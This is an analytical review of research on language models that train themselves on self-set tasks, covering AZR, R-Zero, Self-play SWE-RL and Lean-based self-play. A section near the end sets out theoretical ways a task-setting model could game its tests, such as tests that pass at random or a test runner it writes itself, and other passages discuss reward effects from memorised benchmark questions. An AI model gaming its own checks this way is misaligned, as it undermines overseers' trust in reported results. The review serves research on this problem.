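AZR's algorithm is a variant of REINFORCE++, one of the six algorithms they compared. REINFORCE++ scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, with 69.7% on the new problems. But that comparison probably used short training runs, because its GRPO figures match those from step 150 above, when GRPO had also lost little.

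Comparing results problem by problem is more informative than comparing averages. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of LiveCodeBench problems that the researchers list individually, the trained model solved 20. The base model solved 19 of those, plus four that the trained model did not solve.

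In mathematics, a model can sometimes pass this kind of test by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the problems. The researchers therefore read the working behind rare correct answers. They found at least one attempt with correct working for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and for five of six comparable AIME problems.

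One AIME solution that they print as correct makes this judgement look less clear-cut. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so it gets the right answer, 73, though its method is sound. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the results for programming were much the same and programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

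The test can also detect a real gain. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored well above the base model no matter how many attempts each had. Unlike RLVR, imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems Qwen could solve.

### The independent study of AZR

In October 2025 Chae and colleagues ran the same test on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder versions of AZR, using HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. AZR did better than the base models when given few attempts. With many attempts the base models did better, but their lead was not statistically significant.

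They take this as a sign that AZR preserves the base model's range better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because the tasks keep changing. That may be right, but their pass@k curves cover only AZR and its starting models, so the comparison relies on other people's experiments with other models. A non-significant difference is also compatible with a small loss, no change or a small gain. The curves do make it unlikely that AZR greatly widened the range of problems these two models can solve, at least on these tests.

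The researchers also tested whether the proposer's tasks get harder during training. They collected 800 deduction tasks from different points in a run and had two fixed models, the trained AZR model and its untrained base model, attempt each task eight times. The models solved later tasks less often and wrote longer responses to them. Since the solvers did not change, this is good evidence for WIRED's claim that the tasks become harder, although needlessly convoluted code would also lower the solve rate. AZR's response length varied more with difficulty than the base model's did.

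They also observed entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs lose variety. Entropy here is the average of −log *p* over the tokens the model writes, where *p* is the probability it gave each token, so it falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens it writes. It fell in all three setups they tracked. It stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter model whose proposer they left untrained, probably because training both roles means twice as many updates pushing in the same direction. The proposer's outputs stayed more varied than the solver's.

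Entropy collapse would help explain the pass@k curves, because fifty nearly identical attempts are only slightly more likely to include a correct answer than one attempt. It is probably not the full explanation, because when Yue and colleagues made a trained model's outputs random enough to match the base model's entropy, its results with many attempts improved only slightly.

Training left about 46% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter AZR model exactly unchanged. That share was higher in models trained by RLVR from the same starting point and lower in models trained by supervised fine-tuning. It is hard to infer from this how the model's abilities changed, since changing a few parameters can matter more than changing many.

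The changed proposer reward that cost AZR 2% in accuracy was

proposer's reward = 1 − 2 × |solve rate − 0.5|

except for tasks that the solver always or never gets right, which still earn 0. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts now earns 0.25 instead of 0.875, and one it gets right half the time earns 1 instead of 0.5. The change had little effect on entropy.

Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer is "the critical component for improvement". Their experiments support this only weakly. Harder tasks are not necessarily more useful, and training the proposer added little to the scores in the original experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

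### The Invisible Leash

Chae and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why AZR cannot go beyond its base model. They adapted it from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*. In simplified form, each update multiplies the probability of a response by a weight that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = old probability × weight ÷ sum over all responses

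If an answer has zero probability before an update, it has zero probability afterwards, however large the weight. AZR learns only from responses that its current model writes, so an answer that is impossible for the base model remains impossible after one update and, by the same reasoning, after 500. This is still true when the model sets its own tasks, although doing so changes what it practises.

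The logic is valid, but its premise almost never holds. A language model turns scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each token's score and divides each result by the total. Since *e* to any power is greater than zero, every token has some chance of coming next, and so does every finite text. (Sampling settings can cut off the least likely tokens, as those of Yue and colleagues did, so some texts were impossible in their test.) Wu, Xuan and colleagues make this point in the current version of their paper. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier version, whose subtitle was "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin". The subtitle is now "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

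Chae and colleagues offer a fallback version of the argument for answers with tiny probabilities. They conclude that the total probability of these answers stays negligible because one update can multiply it by at most some fixed factor. But these factors compound, so if the limit were 1.05 per update, 500 updates would allow growth by a factor of about 40 billion.

In practice, the obstacle is that the model hardly ever writes such answers. A right answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly never turn up during training, so no reward can raise its probability directly. It could still become more likely indirectly, because all tasks share the same weights and success on one can help with another. The formula leaves out this indirect effect. Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove that if training reweighted each question's responses separately, as the formula describes, pass@k could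 never fall for any *k*. Since it does fall in real training runs, the shared weights must matter.

The limit therefore depends on how many attempts one is willing to draw. Wu, Xuan and colleagues show this with ProRL, a small model from Nvidia that went through unusually long reinforcement learning. The percentages below are for a task about dice and for colouring a graph with 20 points:

| Attempts | Dice, base model | Dice, ProRL | Graph colouring, base model | Graph colouring, ProRL |
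|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 88 |
| 8 | 2 | 92 | 2 | 100 |
| 128 | 32 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 48 | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 86 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 8,192 | 100 | 100 | – | – |

A researcher who stopped at two attempts would conclude that both of ProRL's abilities were new. After 8,192 attempts, all the dice problems count as ones the base model could already solve. Even 8,192 failures would not prove that a problem is beyond the model, because they show with 95% confidence only that its chance of success on each attempt is below about 1 in 2,700. For a user, needing one attempt instead of thousands is as good as a new ability, particularly if there is no checker to pick out the right answer.

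### Longer training and combined skills

A common reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. The main test of this reply here is ProRL, which used several measures to keep the model's outputs varied over a long run. The original ProRL paper says in its title that such training "expands reasoning boundaries". *The Invisible Leash* shares four of its eight authors with ProRL, which makes its later results more interesting.

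Across 3,404 questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved. It also failed on 175 that its starting model did solve. On the puzzle task Boxnet, ProRL was still clearly ahead after 16,384 attempts, at 49% against 35%. On one called leg counting, it led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024. Long training does seem to extend a model's reach on some tasks, then, while narrowing it overall. (ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, so it is not a close parallel to AZR.)

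Another reply is that a model can reach new answers by combining skills it already has. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, it will get the whole calculation right about once in a million attempts. If practice on short calculations raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will get all 20 right about 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but no realistic number of attempts would have shown that it could complete the calculation.

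The closest experiment to this is in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which generated random arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five or ten steps, rewarding answers by how close they were to correct. After training, the model scored higher on new problems than the untrained model did with the best of 16 attempts. The paper attributes this to the model's accurate single-step arithmetic carrying over to longer calculations. Sixteen attempts is a much weaker test than the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues allowed, and a Llama model failed it. Still, the result shows how RLVR might go beyond what a base model can do in a reasonable number of attempts.

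*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the same position in its title. In principle, AZR should be able to benefit from a curriculum, since its proposer supplies increasingly difficult tasks. One could test this by training AZR only on short programs, then comparing its results on much longer ones with thousands of attempts by the base model.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

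So far, the argument has assumed that the rewards cause the improvement. The random-reward finding in Hills's article, which casts doubt on this, comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on the same problems with different rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
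| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards, or got worse. Correct rewards also had a much clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are more recent than the models' training data. The other rewards changed scores on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

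Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python in its answers, even though it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers to MATH500 problems. Of the answers with Python, 61% were right, compared with 28% of the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share with Python rose to about 90% or higher.

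The later version of *Spurious Rewards*, for the 2026 ICML conference, explains how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training objective limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Under random rewards, a token whose probability has moved beyond this limit is, on average, pushed back toward its old value. A token that starts at 85% would have to rise above 102% to be pushed down, which is impossible. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common, whatever the reward.

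This matters for AZR because its objective, PPO, has the same kind of limit. Plain Qwen2.5-7B, one of AZR's starting models, also improved clearly when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers. Since AZR practises only on Python, it could easily encourage a Qwen model to reason in code, which might raise its maths scores even if it learned no mathematics. However, AZR also improved the two Llama-based models that Liu and colleagues tested, and random rewards usually don't help Llama models.

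A good control would be to run AZR as usual but shuffle the solver's rewards among its responses before every update. This would remove only the connection between reward and correctness, leaving the tasks and the share of rewarded responses the same. If most of the maths gain remained, the checker would account for little of it. *Spurious Rewards* recommends baselines of this kind, along with tests on several families of models.

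The tasks could also have an effect of their own. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo model random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. If wording alone can make that difference, repeated training on Python puzzles might too.

Trying different prompts on the base model is a control that requires no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported too low a score for the model before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model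 does when tested properly. For AZR, one would test the base model with various prompts, including one that asks it to reason in Python, and count only AZR's gain over the best resulting score.

### Test questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word:

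| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks for how many such n the number 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly. Llama's 3.8% shows that a few endings are easy to guess, but Qwen2.5 must have seen many of these problems during pretraining.

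On their own random arithmetic problems, which no model can have seen, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers ruined its performance. They conclude that uninformative rewards had only helped the model retrieve answers it remembered. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the same hypothesis and looks for the point at which a model switches from reasoning to retrieval.

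Others disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts less weight on leaked questions and describes training under random rewards as mainly changing the entropy of the model's outputs. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations: amplified habits, leaked questions, and the general strength of the models. It considers the matter open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models.

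The leaked questions cast doubt on some of AZR's gains, but not all. Three of its six maths tests have counterparts in the upper rows of the table, so better recall could explain part of the improvement on them. On Minerva, where Qwen2.5 completed almost no questions from memory, the best 7-billion-parameter AZR model more than doubled its number of correct answers. Recall can hardly explain that, though a better answer format might. However, this AZR model started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not test. Testing on newly generated problems would settle how much recall contributes, and such problems are easy to produce for arithmetic and short programs.

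### Copying and the mathematical results of 2026

In 2026 AI models solved mathematical problems whose solutions nobody had written down, so WIRED's word "copycats" describes that work poorly. In October Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which gives a faster method for a standard logic problem than most computer scientists had thought possible. An internal Claude model found the core of it without human input. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

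This does not contradict the findings of Yue and colleagues, who studied much smaller models on much easier problems. A new proof may consist entirely of steps that a model could already take, in an order that no one had tried. Nobody can afford to test whether the base model could have found the same proof in a billion attempts.

The proofs are not evidence for self-set tasks either. They show what a finished model can do, and any part of its training may have contributed, from mathematical papers in the pretraining data to RLVR on problems that people wrote. To show that self-set tasks helped, a company would have to train two models that differ only in whether they practised on such tasks, then test both on the same open problems with the same number of attempts.

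## How to tell whether self-training keeps working

AZR's published curves only partly show what would happen beyond 500 steps. Zhao and colleagues tracked their models on three tests similar to the training tasks, in which a model predicts a program's input or output. The 3-billion-parameter model levelled off at around step 200, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving after that. No run was long enough to show where the larger models stop improving, which could be soon after step 500.

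Other groups have since run similar systems for longer. Most of their curves flatten, and some fall.

### What to plot

| Plot | Sign of trouble | How the plot can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out tests | It levels off, or falls from a peak | A change of a point or two may be noise |
| Solve rate on the model's own tasks | It settles near 0 or 1, where neither role learns anything | It can stay flat while the model improves, because the tasks get harder |
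| Variety of the tasks | It falls as new tasks come to resemble old ones | Longer tasks can raise it without being more varied |
| Correctness of the answers used as targets | It falls as the tasks get harder | Whoever judges the answers may be wrong too |

The held-out score is the measure that matters, and the other three help explain why it stopped rising. The solve rate is the easiest to record but probably the hardest to interpret. If the proposer works as intended, the solver may get half its tasks right at both the start and the end of a run. Checking whether the tasks are getting harder requires a fixed solver, as in Chae and colleagues' test of AZR.

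Both of Zhao and colleagues' measures of task variety rose over 500 steps of training, so AZR's tasks did not obviously narrow in that time. The last plot would be almost flat for AZR because Python computes the answers, but it matters much more for systems without such a checker.

### R-Zero's answers by majority vote

The best-documented of these systems is R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues, at Tencent and three American universities, released in August 2025. It sets itself mathematics questions in ordinary language, and no program supplies the answers. Two copies of the same base model, a Challenger and a Solver, train separately in rounds:

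1. The Challenger trains for five steps. For each question it writes, the Solver gives ten answers, and the most common one counts as correct.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those where between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree with the most common one.
3. The Solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps, with the most common answers as its targets.

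The Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |agreement − 0.5| − repetition penalty

but never less than 0. Agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one, and the penalty is the share of the batch taken up by the question's group of near-duplicates.

Suppose the Challenger generates the problem 17 × 24, and the Solver answers 418 five times, 408 four times and 398 once. Agreement is 0.5, so the Challenger receives the full reward apart from any penalty. The question enters the training set, and the Solver learns to give the wrong answer, 418.

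This design has a built-in conflict. A vote is most reliable when nearly all the answers agree, but the filter discards those questions as too easy. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that split the vote, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

The table gives average scores on seven maths tests after each round. The last row is the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's target answers that Google's Gemini judged correct:

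| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct targets, 4 billion | – | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The largest of the three models went the most rounds before its score fell, and an 8-billion-parameter model was still improving slowly at round 3, where its curve ends. The later decline, which Huang and colleagues call a collapse, left every model well above its starting score, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model regained more than a point in round 4. "Collapse" therefore seems a strong word, and it is safer to conclude that the gains stopped early.

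The loss of correct answers is much clearer. The share of correct targets fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% in a separate check of 200 questions per round, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Both judges' results show a decline, though at different levels. VentureBeat, an American technology news site, reported that Huang acknowledged this as a fundamental problem for self-evolving models and described R-Zero as a proof of concept.

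However, wrong targets cannot fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its targets were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only about half were.

Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles, as AZR does. The model's score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, and by the third round only 33% of its targets were correct. They suspect a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself, which would make AZR's checker even more important.

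### What running the code prevents

AZR computes its target answers by running Python, so a wrong answer such as 418 could never become the target for 17 × 24. Python is as reliable on a complicated program as on a simple one, so the targets do not get worse as the tasks get harder. Reliable targets do not guarantee better scores in a short run. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero beat AZR in maths by about one point on the 8-billion-parameter model and roughly three on the 4-billion one, although R-Zero had practised on maths and AZR on code.

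A task can have a correct answer and still not be worth solving. The clearest evidence comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A second model, the Conjecturer, wrote practice problems. When its reward depended only on the solve rate, over 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", and the conclusions grew very long. These problems were hard enough to earn a reward but did not help with the theorems the researchers wanted to prove.

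AZR rewards its proposer in nearly the same way. Its published runs show little sign of such drift, apart from some needlessly convoluted code, but they were much shorter.

R-Zero's questions drifted too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured variety by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. R-Zero's score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered, but only because the questions had become far longer and so contained more word pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model, which the researchers attribute mainly to their length. The run would have looked healthy to anyone who checked only difficulty and the later variety scores, so task length should be plotted alongside them.

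### Model collapse

Huang and colleagues suggest that R-Zero may also suffer from a form of model collapse, in which models degrade after repeated training on model output. If 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method, and its successor learns by imitating 100 of the model's solutions chosen at random, there is about a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) that none of the 100 will use that method, leaving the successor no example of it. Over many generations, rare methods tend to disappear, while common mistakes survive because plain imitation does not remove them.

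Reinforcing only the solutions that pass a checker makes common mistakes less likely. Each round also adds information the model could not reliably supply itself, namely which of its answers were right. Results about plain imitation, which has no checker, are therefore a poor guide to AZR. R-Zero falls in between, because its majority vote removes occasional mistakes but not those the model makes most of the time.

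Filtering does not bring back a rare method that has stopped appearing, though, and it may speed up the loss of rare methods by reinforcing whichever correct method is already most common. Chae and colleagues observed this narrowing, called entropy collapse, in AZR. Bailey and colleagues show how it can stall the system. As the solver's attempts become more alike, it tends to solve a problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it has little left to learn from.

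*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses a different family of self-play methods from AZR's as imitation learning, and argues that they cannot improve indefinitely. In its experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. An imitator has little left to gain once it matches its target. AZR has no such target, so this argument does not apply to it.

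### Adding human examples and rewarding variety

Yu and colleagues' own system, R-Few, adds a few human examples to R-Zero. They drew 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The Challenger sees up to five of these examples before it writes a question, and the Solver trains on them alongside the Challenger's questions. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

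| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the examples, the larger model scored slightly higher than General-Reasoner, which was trained on all of them, but the smaller model still scored well below it. R-Few's questions also stayed stable in length and variety, which suggests that the examples prevented the drift seen in R-Zero.

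The comparison lacks an important control, a model trained on the same 11,600 examples without self-play, so readers cannot tell how much of the three-point gain over R-Zero comes from steadier self-play and how much from ordinary training on good data. Yu and colleagues also say only that R-Few *delays* the plateau, and they trained their Solver for just 100 steps.

Huang and colleagues report a control of this kind for a different order of training, with R-Zero first and human-labelled maths problems afterwards. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 after training on the human-labelled problems alone, and 51.3 when two rounds of R-Zero came first. With three rounds of R-Zero first, it scored only 49.6, even though its score from R-Zero alone had still risen in the third round. The 8-billion-parameter model did best with three rounds, scoring 56.8 compared with 53.2. These are single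 runs, but they suggest that self-training can prepare a model for human data, and that the best time to stop may come before the score from self-training alone peaks.

Penalising repetition also helped in R-Zero. Without the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Bonuses for variety made no significant difference in AZR, perhaps because it already prompts the model to create tasks unlike earlier ones.

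Bailey and colleagues tackle pointless tasks more directly. They prompt the Conjecturer with a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and ask for a simpler, related problem. A third copy of the base model, the Guide, then scores the problem for relevance and clarity, and the Conjecturer's reward is

solve-rate reward × Guide's score

so a convoluted problem earns little even if its difficulty is ideal. The Guide's score stayed high throughout training. This took some human work, however. The researchers read the generated problems during a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

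### The longest runs

*StudyBench* (2026) tested whether more computing time would help. It ran five self-improvement methods for longer on Qwen3-8B, three that train the model and two that only improve the material it reads before answering. The longest run, of R-Zero, took 614 GPU hours. AZR, which was not among the five, had taken about 240 hours on the same type of chip with a model of similar size. All five methods ended in a noisy plateau or a decline. One of them made the same early jump in three runs and gained nothing from the last 54 of its 62.5 hours. *StudyBench* concludes that further progress would need a different method, "not a longer one".

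*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, had more encouraging results. It extended self-play to five rounds, and its 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. Larger models seem to level off later, as with AZR and R-Zero, but five rounds is too few to say how much later.

Bailey and colleagues ran by far the longest post-training experiment of these. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained for 200 rounds and produced 6.3 million responses, compared with fewer than a million in a full AZR run. With the Guide, it passed the ceiling projected for ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. By the end, it had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each.

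That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and had trained on those same theorems. The main curve counts every theorem proved so far, so it can't fall even if the model gets worse. Bailey and colleagues also plot the share of theorems proved within eight attempts in each round. That share can fall, but it rose steadily.

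Their experiment may also help explain a puzzling result from AZR, where training the proposer added only 1.4 points. Bailey and colleagues found that with an untrained Conjecturer, the solver soon learned all it could from the Conjecturer's problems. Training the proposer may therefore matter much more in a long run than in AZR's 500 steps.

To estimate where the gains would end, they fitted this formula:

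share proved = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> ÷ *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *C* is the number of responses so far, *R*<sub>0</sub> the share proved at the start, and *A* the ceiling. The share proved is halfway from *R*<sub>0</sub> to *A* when *C* equals *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and *B* controls how quickly it approaches the ceiling. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning, and leaving out half of the data points changed it by only about 1.1%.

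For self-play from random weights, Levine and six co-authors trained on up to 34 billion tokens. They had first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict, but it could have earned that reward by adding random bytes, much as Oudeyer's first agents got stuck on noise. They instead reward sequences that would push the learner's weights along the direction of its recent progress. Programs drawn from a fixed distribution improved the learner far more slowly, so adapting the tasks clearly helped. The prediction error on natural data followed

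error = *E* + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where *C* is computing power and *E* is the lowest error the method can approach. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the computing power would remove about a fifth of the remaining gap. This curve cannot get worse either, because it includes only models that beat every cheaper one.

Both formulas have a limit built in, so a good fit is not evidence that a limit exists. They are still useful for estimating how much a longer run would gain, but they don't support the idea of endless learning.

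## How to choose a checker for tasks other than short programs

AZR can use Python to check answers because all its tasks are short programs. Training a model on other tasks, such as repairing large software projects or answering questions about biology, requires another way to decide whether an answer is right. The choice of checker determines what the model can practise, how much the training run costs and which mistakes the model may learn. It also usually reintroduces some human material.

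The two other systems that WIRED mentioned in *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions* use different checkers. Self-play SWE-RL relies on software tests, while Agent0 takes a majority vote among answers that the model worked out using Python.

### Software tests

A software test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. A test for a multiplication function might call it with 17 and 24 and fail unless it returns 408. Tests can check any behaviour that a programmer has expressed as code. That includes a lot of everyday software work, but tests can't check whether the code is readable or whether anyone needed the feature.

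Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model at Meta, with partners at the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon, to break real software and then repair it. As in AZR, one model plays both roles. Each task starts from a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, inside a sealed environment where the model can run commands and edit files:

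1. As the injector, the model explores the repository, works out how to run its tests and selects some that pass.
2. It damages the code until some of these tests fail, either by deleting parts of it or by undoing past changes recorded in the project's history.
3. It deletes or weakens tests so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug.
4. A program checks that the task is valid.
5. As the solver, the model receives the damaged code and the tests that the injector removed, and writes a repair.
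6. The system restores the original test files and runs them. The repair counts only if every test passes.

The validity checks are stricter than AZR's. One check restores the damaged files one at a time and requires each restoration to make at least one failing test pass, so the injector can't add irrelevant changes to a bug. The system restores the test files in the last step, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It also deletes the project's history before the solver starts, since the solver could otherwise find the correct code there.

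When a repair fails, the damaged code and the failed repair can together become a new task. Wei and colleagues added these tasks because they look more like the bugs programmers make, in code that is complete but wrong.

The injector's reward is a harsher version of AZR's rule:

injector's reward = −1, if the task fails a validity check

injector's reward = −0.8, if the solve rate is 0 or 1

injector's reward = 1 − 1.8 × solve rate, otherwise

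The injector earns 0.775 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, and only 0.1 if it succeeds in four. Because the number of successes varies by chance, the injector's average reward is highest for bugs that the solver repairs about 20% of the time. But rewarding the injector for any valid bug, whatever its difficulty, worked almost as well. The researchers suspect that the injector can learn very little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number.

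The starting model was CWM-sft, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had received supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. After 150 steps of self-play, its score had risen by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained CWM-sft on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected, and the self-play model scored higher throughout. This comparison is much better controlled than AZR's main table because both runs used the same starting model, environments and settings. The test problems were described in ordinary English, and the self-play model had seen no such descriptions during this training.

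Creating new bugs also seems to have helped. A solver that trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play improved less than one that kept creating new ones.

All this took a lot of computing power. A standard run used 512 Nvidia H100 chips, 448 of them just to generate the model's attempts, whereas a run of the 7-billion-parameter AZR model needs four data-centre chips.

Nobody wrote bug reports or repair exercises for the self-play run, but people wrote the software, including the correct code that the injector deletes. They presumably wrote most of the tests too, since the validity checks accept only test files that were already in the repository. A project without good tests would be of little use. Wei and colleagues regard this dependence on real code as a strength. They argue that someone who could interact only with a Python interpreter would learn the intricacies of Python but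 none of the knowledge contained in real projects, which is a fair criticism of AZR.

### How a task-setter can defeat the tests

The appendix to the same paper probably has the best account of what could go wrong. The injector gets the most reward when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, so its ideal task is one that always has a 20% success rate, however good the solver becomes. A test that passes at random 20% of the time would achieve this. If the system required repeatable results, the test could base its verdict on the text of the solver's code. The same repair would then always get the same result, but each new repair would effectively pass or fail at random. Running each test twice, as AZR does with its programs, would not detect this.

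Restoring the original tests prevents this version, but the injector could still put the random failure into the software itself and scramble the code so that no solver could find it. In Self-play SWE-RL, the injector also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their results, so it has more ways to cheat than AZR's proposer.

A milder strategy involves no cheating and would also work in AZR. Suppose the solver finds long multiplication difficult. The proposer can start with 17 × 24 and add digits whenever the solver improves, which keeps the solve rate at the level that earns the proposer reward. Every task is valid and the tasks do get harder, but the model practises only multiplication.

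Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical, not as things their model did. They did find that when they simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Instructions to delete large pieces of code worked better, and mixing these with instructions to undo historical changes worked best.

They advise basing the tasks on varied real code and stopping self-play before the task-setter discovers its best strategy. More self-play does not always improve systems like this one and AZR, because the task-setter can win by setting useless tasks. In Go, a player can win only by playing better, so more self-play brings a program closer to perfect play.

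### Tests that a model writes

Existing tests limit a system to existing software. One way around this is to write the solution before the problem. In *BenchEvolver*, Wu, Li and colleagues take a programming problem with a known solution, make the solution more complex, and then derive a new problem statement and tests from what the changed program does. The answer is therefore correct by construction, although the statement can still describe it badly. Starting from LiveCodeBench problems, they produced 91 harder ones, on which average pass rates were 41.3 points lower. They also report that the new problems remained hard for the model that made them, as self-training requires.

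*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) has a model write the checkers. For each family of logic puzzles, the model writes one program that generates puzzles and another that validates answers. Two rounds of this expanded 400 families to 953, and 5,718 puzzles to 21,389. To catch faulty checkers, separate agents try to solve the puzzles by writing code, without seeing the intended solution, and the system discards ambiguous puzzles. This should catch a careless mistake in one program, but it is less likely to catch a misreading that all the agents share, particularly if they run on the same model.

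### Formal proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects plausible but wrong arguments. It can check proofs of any mathematical claim that someone has stated in its language. Checking a proof attempt usually takes much less compute than generating one.

Ordinary mathematical writing runs to terabytes, but *LeanConjecturer* (2025) points out that Lean's library and the usual test sets supply relatively few human-written theorems and proofs to learn from. Its system therefore generates conjectures automatically and uses them for reinforcement learning, which improved a model's proofs, particularly in topology and set theory.

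Bailey and colleagues' self-play system also relies on Lean, but people still supplied its target theorems and the instructions for the Guide, which scores the problems the Conjecturer generates.

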